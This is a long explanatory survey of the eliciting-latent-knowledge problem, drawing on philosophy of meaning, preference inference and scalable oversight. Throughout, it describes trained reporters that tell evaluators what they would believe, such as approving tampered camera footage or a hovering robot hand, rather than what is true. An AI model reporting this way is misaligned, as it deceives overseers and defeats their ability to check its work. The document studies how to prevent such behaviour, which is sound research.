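In the intended version, the system makes its inference in its own model and translates only the result. Suppose a video shows a cat in a room. In one of the system's histories the cat is there, and in another someone has hacked the camera. The map c sends the first history to "there is a cat" and the second to "someone has hacked the camera". HumanAnswer in effect uses a different map, which works out what video a history would produce and predicts what a person would infer from it. If the hack is good enough, this map sends both histories to "there is a cat".

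As with the frozen picture in the SmartVault, the person reasons correctly from too little information. The system can give the same wrong answer using only a human understanding of how the world produces videos, without a model of human psychology.

HumanAnswer may also be simpler to specify. It uses P and O, which people presumably learned by looking for a fairly simple explanation of their experience. IntendedAnswer needs c, which must connect two models that nobody designed to match. Christiano was not confident in this comparison, partly because c and the system's own model together determine most of the human model.

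The map c necessarily discards anything that people have no concept for. If the system models bacteria but people have no concept of them, people can learn from c that Alice is sick but not why, and the course of her illness will look random to them. Christiano tentatively accepts this, because events that people cannot understand are harmful only if they have consequences that people do understand.

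People might find c by studying the predictor's model until the right correspondence became obvious. Christiano and colleagues think understanding might "click into place" this way, but they want to know how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might face. In 2021 they were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

### Two nuts and a strange kind of addition

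Christiano's formulas assume there is a right map c. Philosophers have asked what could make one interpretation right when others fit the same examples. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) considers a teacher who points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." The learner may think "two" is the name of this group of nuts. The teacher could say "This number is called 'two'", but that helps only a learner who already understands "number". Similarly, holding up a chess piece and saying "This is the king" explains how to use the piece only to someone who already knows a good deal about games.

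Like pointing, labelling a video can leave it unclear what the person means. A "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" could refer to the room, to the picture, or to what a viewer would believe. People take the question to be about the room because they already know what such questions are for, but a reporter trained only on the labels lacks that background.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes an argument that Saul Kripke developed from Wittgenstein's work and published as a book in 1982. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

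x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

A person is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic claims that they should say 5, because by "plus" they have always meant quus. The sceptic grants that this claim about what they meant is surely false but asks what fact about the person makes it false. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's explanation of why past use does not settle the matter: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples."

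An obvious answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. One of the sceptic's objections is that this answer doesn't allow for consistent mistakes. Some people are disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5 every time. If their dispositions settle what they mean by "plus", then 10 is the right answer for them and they have made no error. The same theory implies that, for the engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of loop, "correct" means whatever the engineer is disposed to call correct. The human simulator would then be the intended model by definition.

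One could instead appeal to what people would say under ideal conditions. The sceptic replies that neither of the two ways to describe those conditions works. If we describe them physically, for example by giving the person a much larger brain, nobody knows what the person would say, and they might go mad. If we stipulate that the person succeeds in doing what they intend, we assume that they already intend addition and not quus. Defining the intended concept as what evaluators would say with unlimited time and help faces a similar difficulty, because someone has to specify the help, and that choice may already depend on what the evaluators meant.

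The sceptic also rejects the argument that the person means addition because addition is the simplest hypothesis. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic claims that there is no fact about what the person means. On the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, we may say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. This allows a community to correct one careless engineer, but it is less clear how a mistake that everyone makes could count as a mistake.

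### Cats, cherries and reporters

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion from mathematical logic. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes the simplest version, in which the word "cat" might refer to cherries. In a world with a cat on a mat and a cherry in a tree, we can reinterpret "cat" to refer to the cherry and "is on the mat" to mean what we mean by "is in the tree", and make the opposite changes to "cherry" and "is in the tree". "The cat is on the mat" is still true, because the cherry is in the tree. If every other word changes to match, each true sentence stays true and each false one stays false, so adding more true sentences does not rule out the new interpretation.

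According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam treats causality as one more relation that is open to interpretation, so the fact that cats cause people to use the word "cat" does not settle that the word refers to cats. He thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he used this result to argue against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that our words refer to a world whose structure is independent of how we describe it.

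A similar problem can arise for reporters. A reporter is trained to interpret the predictor's internal state in a way that makes people's answers come out true, and a large predictor may allow many such interpretations. If eggs and diamonds happened to appear together in all the training examples, a reporter might take "diamond" to refer to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs. It would be translating rather than simulating anyone, but it would have the wrong meaning for "diamond". Corrections can come only from the human side, whereas speakers of either language can point out a mistake in a translation between two human languages.

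An example with eggs and no diamond would rule out that reading, but not a reporter that works out what people would answer and then finds some feature of the predictor's state to match. Logic puts few limits on such matching, because a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true.

Researchers who study how neural networks work face the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which implies that if researchers may use any mapping between a network and an algorithm, however complicated, they can in principle show that the network implements any suitable algorithm. The paper accepts such a mapping as an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour, because it would allow people to control that behaviour.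 But researchers usually also want to predict what the network will do on new versions of a task, and a mapping that works only for the old version doesn't help them do that. New cases can therefore expose a contrived mapping if someone can check the answers, but in the SmartVault people can't check the new cases that matter most.

### Natural properties

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis replies that the way the world is makes some interpretations better than others. Bas van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), describes Lewis's solution as the view that classes of things are real and that some are "natural" while others are arbitrary. Tigers, for example, are alike in ways that do not depend on us, and they have more in common than animals that look like tigers from a distance. If both classes fit the way people use the word "tiger", the word refers to tigers, because they form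 the more natural class.

This is encouraging for the SmartVault, since "is a diamond" seems more natural than "looks like a diamond on this camera". But Lewis's view concerns what words mean, and a training method would find the right meaning only if it also favoured natural properties. Some of the properties that developers care about, such as being a helpful answer, may not be very natural either, whereas what an evaluator says is an observable event. Critics of Lewis have also suggested that what we count as natural is partly a matter of convention. If they are right, a system with different interests could classify things differently without being mistaken.

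### When two models must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

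- Mediation means that the latent variable explains the whole connection between the observations. For anyone who knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy means that X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. An observer can work out the temperature from either of two distant regions of the gas, and once they know it, they learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

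Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice's is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent variable must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent variable, since each observation determines it. Naturalness is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's is a function of X₁ only if X₁ determines it. The same is true of X₂.

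The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every possible bias of the coin equally likely beforehand. The two batches have the same majority about 98% of the time, so either batch nearly determines the majority in the other. The batches are related only through the coin's bias, so the bias must nearly determine the majority as well.

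Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latent variables do not always exist. In the SmartVault, for example, let X₁ be the camera's picture and X₂ the result of a physical search. "The diamond is in the vault" satisfies redundancy only if the picture alone is enough to establish whether it is true, and a picture from a frozen camera is not. Other observations, such as light from different faces of the diamond, might work better. But the theorem also requires both agents to assign the same probabilities to the observations, and a predictor that understands tampering will disagree with people in the cases where they most need its help. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists, and developers would still have to find it.

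### Evidence of shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully joined parts of separately trained networks. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a small network that learned to compress images of handwritten digits. When researchers trained it several times from different random starting points, the internal representations were nearly the same apart from changes, such as rotations, that preserve the distances between points. This matters for Putnam's argument because exchanging cats and cherries would usually change how far each is from other things, so far fewer translations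 are possible if distances must be preserved.

That comparison was between copies of one network trained on the same images, which is much easier than comparing a person with a powerful predictor. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reports that most studies find some convergence between models trained on similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear. One possible reason it gives for convergence is that larger models can represent more solutions, so two of them are more likely to have one in common. Another is that fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a single task. Both reasons suggest that powerful models will come to resemble one another, but not that they will keep resembling us.

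### Whether clear cases are enough

Another reply is that developers don't need to settle what fixes meaning. Kripke's sceptic admits that the claim about quus is false. Wittgenstein notes that a newcomer to a strange country can sometimes learn the language from people who point at things and name them, though the newcomer will guess wrong at times. Christiano and colleagues describe the facts in the SmartVault as "pretty straightforward". People understand what it means for a camera to give a false picture of a room, whatever physicists eventually discover about the diamond. A reporter that uses "diamond" for eggs is wrong by anyone's standard, even if philosophers cannot agree on why.

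This is a good reason not to treat every question as if it were about ghosts. It also limits what the sceptical arguments show about AI, because developers can aim for the right answer in clear cases without a theory of meaning. But the practical problem remains, because even if everyone agrees what the reporter should say when the camera is frozen, the labels can still fit a reporter that doesn't say it as well as one that does.

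### Whether language models have already solved the problem

The systems in the examples so far learn a concept from labels alone, but language models start with much more information. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people in ordinary situations. He saw this as evidence against earlier claims that it would be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics replied that they had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting a system to act on them. Barnett had distinguished between these two problems and claimed progress only on the first, so part of the dispute was about what earlier writers had meant.

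Barnett's argument weakens the case that human concepts are out of reach. A model that has learned English already knows how people use words, much as the chess player already knows what a piece in a game is. If a developer asks it whether the diamond is still in the vault, it will usually take the question to be about the diamond and not the camera's picture of it. A short sentence can therefore serve as the compressed pointer that Demski describes.

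*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn from human writing to imitate people's compressed model of the world, not the world itself. That would explain why they share our concepts, but it gives little reason to expect a predictor trained on camera footage to share them. Human writing also contains people's mistaken beliefs, so a language model could learn "what people would call true" as easily as "true".

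In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, but might also do some thinking that is quite alien and has no short explanation. They also thought that models might become harder to understand as they improve. If so, it would become harder to tell whether a model is using words to express its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. A model's success with ordinary requests doesn't show which it is doing, because both usually lead to the same answer when people already know the truth.

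Having a concept is also different from acting on it. A language model may be able to explain the difference between code that works and code that an engineer will approve. That would show that it has both concepts, but not which one controls its output after training on the engineer's labels. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested could name a poem's author when asked, but still went along with users who named the wrong poet.

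If a model already has the intended concept, developers may have less to teach it. Choosing one concept from a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, far less than describing the concept from scratch. But the labels have to identify the right concept. If they contain the engineer's predictable mistakes, they match what the engineer approves of better than they match working code, however well the model understands what working code is.

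## Treating human judgements as evidence

An engineer who overlooks one kind of bug still provides useful information about code. A learner with a model of this oversight could rely on most of the engineer's labels, discount those on the affected loops, and judge the code more accurately than the engineer. The first family of proposed fixes therefore treats a human judgement as fallible evidence of the intended concept, rather than as the output to copy. These methods need a model of human error, and researchers disagree mainly about where to get it.

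### What one judgement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clue on a probability. If Y is the fact and J is the judgement, then

P(Y | J) = P(J | Y) · P(Y) / P(J)

Here P(Y) is the prior, the probability that Y is true before seeing the judgement J, and P(Y | J) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. P(J | Y) is the likelihood, the probability that the judge would give J if Y were true.

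Suppose a learner starts with a 95% probability that the diamond in the SmartVault is safe. In the other 5% of cases, a thief has taken it and the camera shows a fake image. The judge says "safe" with probability 0.98 if the diamond is there and 0.95 if the image is fake. After the judge says "safe", the probability that the diamond is safe becomes

0.95 × 0.98 / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.951

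The judgement adds almost no evidence, because the judge would very probably have said the same about a fake. An answer of "not safe" would be stronger evidence. The judge gives it 2% of the time when the diamond is there and 5% of the time when the image is fake, so it would lower the probability that the diamond is there to about 88%. Asking more judges would not help if they all saw the same fake image.

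A human simulator in the same setting predicts the judge's words, so it gives "safe" a probability of about 98%. The contrast is greater when the learner has other information. The predictor in the earlier example gave a 3% chance that the diamond was still inside, and a judgement of "safe" from this judge would raise that only to 3.1%.

The calculation requires figures for the judge's reliability, which the judgements alone do not provide. It also requires a variable that means "the diamond is safe", which a learner may lack if its concepts differ from ours. If a predictor sees everything the judge sees and interprets it better, the judge's answer gives it no new information about the diamond and can only help teach it what people mean by "safe".

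### Noisy choices and shared rewards

Researchers who infer people's goals from their choices usually assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. The standard formula is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β · reward of that choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliable the person is. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so ordinary reward models already treat comparisons as evidence in a sense. But these models assume that errors are random, so they treat a mistake that all the evaluators make, as with the hovering robot hand, as a preference.

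Inverse reinforcement learning uses such formulas to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a two-player game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants and helping them get it. The person may do better by teaching than by just doing the task well, because a useful demonstration shows the robot what matters.

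Games of this kind are now usually called assistance games. They give the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting a folder of drafts is worth 10 points if the user wants it gone and costs 200 if they don't. Keeping the folder is worth nothing, and asking costs 1 point. If the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the user wants the folder gone, the averages are

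delete at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

ask first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

The assistant should therefore ask. Above 99.5% confidence, it does better to delete the folder without asking, so the user loses the protection of being asked if a bad model of the user makes the assistant too confident. Asking also helps only if the user's answer is right. A user who wrongly believes that the drafts have a backup will tell the assistant to delete them.

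Solving such a game is hard because the assistant has to plan while keeping track of everything the person might want. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, tackles a version based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build something without knowing the person's goal. There are about 10^400 possible goals, too many to list. The method extends AlphaZero, which learned board games by combining search with a neural network. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts the person's actions and the reward. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions the players needed to finish a building.

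This is progress on the computational problem, but it provides little evidence about mistaken judgements, because the players knew what they were trying to build and could see the blocks. A harder test would mislead players about what the assistant had built and check whether the assistant still tried to build what they wanted.

Uncertainty about what people want can also give an assistant an incentive to manipulate their values, an incentive Demski describes in *The Pointers Problem*. An assistance game can discourage this by scoring the assistant on what the person wanted at the start. But this requires distinguishing a person who has learned something from one the assistant has manipulated, which again takes a model of how people think.

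### Inverse reward design

A written reward function is also something a fallible person produced. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Let w be the true reward, v the reward the designer wrote, and M the environment they designed it for. The posterior is

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

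P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the behaviour that v produces in M)

The second line applies the noisy-choice formula to designers, who are more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in M that is good according to w.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses maps containing grass, dirt and a target, but the robot is later used on a map that also contains lava. If it takes the written reward literally, it may walk through the lava when that is the shortest route. Lava never appeared on the original maps, so the written reward would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The posterior over the value of lava is therefore the same as the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled several possible rewards from the posterior and had the robot choose a route that did well even under the worst of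 them, which led it to avoid the lava.

The same reasoning applies to human comparisons. The evaluators of OpenAI's simulated robots could not see torque in the video, so their choices were not evidence that torque was unimportant. A learner using this method would stay uncertain about the value of torque instead of setting it to zero.

A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid harmless things. This kind of caution also helps only in cases outside the designer's experience. The robot hand that hovered in front of the object did so in the training environment, and evaluators watched and approved the clips. A learner can discount that approval only if it treats their judgement as fallible even about something they saw.

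### Opposite goals, same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) has as its main result that a person's behaviour alone does not show how much of it to discount as evidence of what the person wants. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to work out R and p from it.

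For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict every action the person would take, so watching for longer would not help. The table shows four explanations that fit the engineer's labels perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the engineer |
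|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational, but overlooks some loops | Working code is good | Wants working code and sometimes misses a bug |
| The reverse of that planner | Working code is bad | Wants broken code and always goes about it the wrong way |
| Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward | One point for each label the engineer actually gives | Wants to give exactly these labels and never makes a mistake |
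| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and labels code by fixed habit |

People would normally accept the first explanation and find the others absurd. The third is still worth taking seriously because it defines a good label as whatever label the engineer gives, a standard that a human simulator meets perfectly.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. They define the reverse planner, −p, as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. It follows that

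(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts adds only two minus signs to the program, so preferring shorter programs does not let us distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The explanations in the last two rows may even be simpler than the true one. Any pair that produces the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and these two contain little else. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is longer. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest code.

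Inferring the wrong reward function could lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The human's behaviour alone does not rule out that reward function.

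The result matters less for eliciting latent knowledge than for learning values. The theft of a diamond leaves traces besides what the judge says, and the predictor has learned from many of them. If a learner has identified which of its variables represents the diamond, it can check the judge's reliability against that variable. The evidence of what a person wants is mainly what they do and say, so there is much less to check their judgements against.

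### How far modest assumptions go

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree when someone has acted against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope to infer the rest from a small set of them and enough data. Demski gives the same reply in *The Pointers Problem* and suggests building such assumptions into AI systems.

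Even weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can eliminate the reversed planner. If they want something and sometimes fail to get it, we can eliminate the bottom two rows of the table too. Researchers have also added more detailed assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. They describe another method as a promising first try. It starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit an agent whose errors are systematic.

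Developers can also study people in cases where the right answer is known. They could give the engineer code they have already tested thoroughly, record which bugs the engineer misses, and use this record to interpret the engineer's labels on new code. This works if the engineer makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new code.

The SmartVault shows what happens if that assumption fails. Suppose developers test the judge with crude fakes and find that only 5% fool them. The thief's fakes are much better and fool the judge 95% of the time. A learner that relies on the test results calculates

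0.95 × 0.98 / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.997

The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but puts the chance of theft at 0.3%, which is below the correct figure of 4.9% by a factor of about 18.

More data can make such an error worse. Suppose the user with the folder of drafts has already deleted ten drafts one at a time, and could have kept each one. The assistant starts by giving equal probability to two possibilities, that deleting a draft is one point better for the user than keeping it and that it is one point worse. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, each deletion has a probability of 0.73 if deleting is better and 0.27 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that deleting is better by about 2.7. After ten deletions those odds are about 22,000 to 1, and the assistant deletes the whole folder without asking. If the user deleted the drafts because they wrongly thought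 the drafts were backed up, every deletion has misled the assistant in the same direction.

Now suppose the assistant assigns a 10% chance to a false belief having reversed all the user's choices. As the user deletes more drafts, the odds rise towards 9 to 1 but never pass it. The assistant is then about 90% confident, so it asks. If it assigned a 50% chance to a reversal, the odds would stay even no matter what the user did, which is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

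Allowing for systematic error therefore prevents false confidence, but it does not reveal whether the user has made the error. To find that out, the assistant needs other information, such as whether the backup exists. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar trade-off in wanting few assumptions, partly because earlier work had shown that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

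### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The user was mistaken about the backup, not about whether drafts are worth keeping. If the assistant had known what the user believed, it could have learned from the deletions that the user doesn't mind losing drafts that exist elsewhere. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. For example, a learner that knows the evaluators believed the robot hand had grasped the object can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

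Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to give an evaluator a probability for every possible course of events, as Lang's earlier work did. They assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. Each piece of behaviour has a true amount of each feature and an amount that the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's values give each feature a weight, and these weights connect two sums:

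true value = sum of (weight × true amount of the feature)

evaluator's rating = sum of (weight × believed amount of the feature)

The learner sees the ratings. If it also knows what the evaluator believed in each case, it can solve for the weights and then apply them to the true amounts.

One of the paper's examples concerns code described by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which is valid but has a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator does not believe any of the four has such a flaw, a learner cannot tell from the ratings how much the evaluator dislikes security flaws. It could infer a reward function that favours them.

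Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 2 points to the code with the hidden flaw, believing that it is valid and has no flaw, and −3 to the fifth piece, which is valid but has a visible flaw. Validity must then be worth 2 and a flaw −5. The true value of the code with the hidden flaw is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, so the learner has corrected the evaluator's mistaken rating.

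Lang and Forré give a general condition for when this works. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the true values that would leave every rating the same. It disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the rated examples are varied enough that the features of any possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of them. Evaluators can therefore make many mistakes, provided the learner accounts for them and each important feature appears somewhere in the evaluator's beliefs.

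The method requires the learner to know a lot in advance. To correct the rating, it had to know that the code contained a hidden flaw and that the evaluator had missed it. Lang and Forré assume that everything about the feedback is known except the weights, so their theory addresses what people value once someone has worked out the facts and what people believe about them. They also note that a trivial model always fits. It contains a single feature, "goodness", and the evaluator's opinion of how much goodness is present. But using this model requires knowing how much goodness each piece of behaviour truly has, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

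Lang and Forré make the demands more realistic by showing that the learner doesn't need the exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so removing that ambiguity usually takes more varied feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. This would work if the same linear translation turned those features into both what is true in human terms and what the evaluator believes. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it in practice.

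### Feedback without a gold standard

Belief models, like the other methods, treat something as fixed, such as the evaluator's features or the way they turn beliefs into ratings. Demski goes further in *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda on how AI systems could learn what people consider correct when nobody can state the standard in full. He proposes that no feedback should count as a gold standard. Any of it could be wrong, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback.

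Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code and later says, "I keep missing bugs in this kind of loop." A learner that treats labels as final cannot use this remark, but the kind Demski wants could use it to reinterpret all the affected labels at once. It could also weigh a colleague's reply that the engineer was being too modest. The rule about loops, which gave the human simulator its advantage, would here help the learner recognise the wrong labels as mistakes.

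The advantage is that developers don't have to describe every human error before training starts. But the learner still needs some reason to treat the engineer's remark as a correction, rather than as just another example of what engineers say. If every level of feedback is open to doubt, the learner must start with assumptions about which kinds of feedback usually help, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. These assumptions could be weaker than a full model of human error, since later feedback can improve them. Demski has described what such a learner should be able to do, but has not given an algorithm for it.

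Demski also doubts that people's behaviour divides neatly into beliefs, values and irrationality. In *The Pointers Problem*, he notes that theorems that derive someone's values from their choices usually require far more choices than anyone could make. One requires the person to choose between every possible way of matching outcomes to states of the world, including many that make no sense. People's choices in the situations they face are weak evidence of what they would want in very different ones.

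### Separating "someone said p" from "p"

Scientist AI would treat nearly everything people write as evidence. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* illustrates how the system would treat data with the sentence "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which can be true even if "Newton has an apple" is false.

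*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data as statements that are either true or false. It turns most sentences into communication acts, which record who claimed what, where and when. It records a sentence as a plain fact only if the sentence reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven theorem. So a website's claim that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that the website made this claim.

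Whenever someone claims p, the system must also consider the statement "p is true" as a latent variable. A component called the Explainer suggests other latent statements that might account for the data. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each one. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

where P₀ is a prior over models of how the world works, preferably one that favours short descriptions, and Dₙ is the rewritten data. To find out whether p is true, a user asks about p itself. A question about what people would say about p is a different question with its own answer.

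Suppose three laboratories report that a drug works. Each would report this with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.2 if it didn't, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 4.5. Starting from even odds, three independent reports raise the probability to about 99%. If all three laboratories copied the same press release, their reports count as one, and the probability is only 82%. Information about sources matters because it can show whether the reports are independent.

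This design removes one of the pressures towards the human simulator. In the engineer's case, a single output had to match the labels, so learning the engineer's mistakes meant repeating them. Scientist AI has separate variables for "the engineer says this code works" and "this code works". It can predict the engineer's mistakes perfectly while giving the second variable a low probability, so it does not lose the 808 bits. The training also never rewards a prediction for its effects after release, such as pleasing a user.

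But separate variables do not guarantee separate meanings. For most contested claims, the data include only what people said about p, not whether p is true. The Predictor might treat "p is true" as "well-informed people would accept p". That reading also explains why many people make the same claim, and it agrees with the measured facts wherever informed people accept the measurements. The two readings give different answers only where informed people are wrong and no measurement in the data shows it.

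Bengio and colleagues offer several reasons to expect the intended reading. The words for p are the same in "p is true" and in "someone said p", so using one meaning for both makes the data easier to compress. That meaning also has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements across many subjects. A hidden second meaning would make the model longer, so it would have to explain the data enough better to offset the added length. They also argue that facts usually cause beliefs, which cause statements, so a model that includes the facts should explain the statements better than one that treats the statements as basic.

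These arguments make strange meanings unlikely, such as one that swaps cats and cherries. They are weaker against "what informed people would accept", which is simple, fits paraphrases and contradictions almost as well, and is a more direct cause of the statements. The measurements and proofs help because they show what plain factual statements mean in some subjects. The system then has to apply that meaning to subjects where it has only claims, much as a reporter trained on easy questions has to apply it to hard ones.

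Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have proved their conclusion, and they describe the argument's two main semantic assumptions as premises that developers should test. These are that facts will play a central part in the best explanations of the data, and that the trained Predictor will not confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning. They suggest comparing the answers to closely matched questions about p and about claims of p, and checking that answers are consistent across paraphrases and translations. A more demanding test would withhold measurements of things people were confidently wrong about, then check whether the answers about p matched the measurements or people's judgements.

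If the meaning remains ambiguous, the Predictor is meant to be uncertain. In the SmartVault example, a Predictor that considered both readings of "the diamond is inside" equally likely would answer about 51%, halfway between the direct translator's 3% and the human simulator's 99.4%. That answer is not very informative, but it would warn the owner that something was wrong. The danger is that the Predictor settles on the wrong reading and answers 99.4%.

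Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network may represent things that it cannot express in words. They argue that the system can still be safe, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such Predictors to be rare and training not to favour them. However, one simple misreading, taking "harm" to mean "what people would recognise as harm", would make a Predictor consistently miss harms that people can't detect. Whether their argument rules this out depends on the same untested assumptions about meaning. Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what the data-rewriting process must achieve, but not a complete algorithm for it.

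## Improving the judge

The second group of proposed fixes keeps human judgements as the training target but gives the evaluator help, usually from AI systems, so that a human simulator has fewer mistakes to copy. Researchers call this work scalable oversight because they want human judgement to remain useful as AI systems take on tasks that people cannot check alone.

### What the judge receives

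In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge receives answers to smaller questions. Suppose the engineer must decide whether a long program works. They split this into smaller questions, such as whether one function handles an empty list correctly, and copies of an AI assistant answer them. The engineer combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train a new model to give such verdicts directly, and that model becomes the assistant for harder questions.

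Recursive reward modelling gives the judge reports from specialised assistants. One assistant might write tests for the program while another explains what each function does. Developers train these assistants by ordinary reward modelling, on tasks that people can already judge. The engineer then rates the whole program with the assistants' help, and the ratings train the next reward model. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea behind such proposals as training AI systems only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller tasks, until a person can evaluate the smallest ones directly.

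A simpler method is to give the judge a critique, which is a model-written list of alleged faults. Checking an alleged bug is often easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. One of these studies found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

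In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each tries to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training the systems by having them play this game in *AI safety via debate*. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then needs to know whether that last reply is right, but little else about either place.

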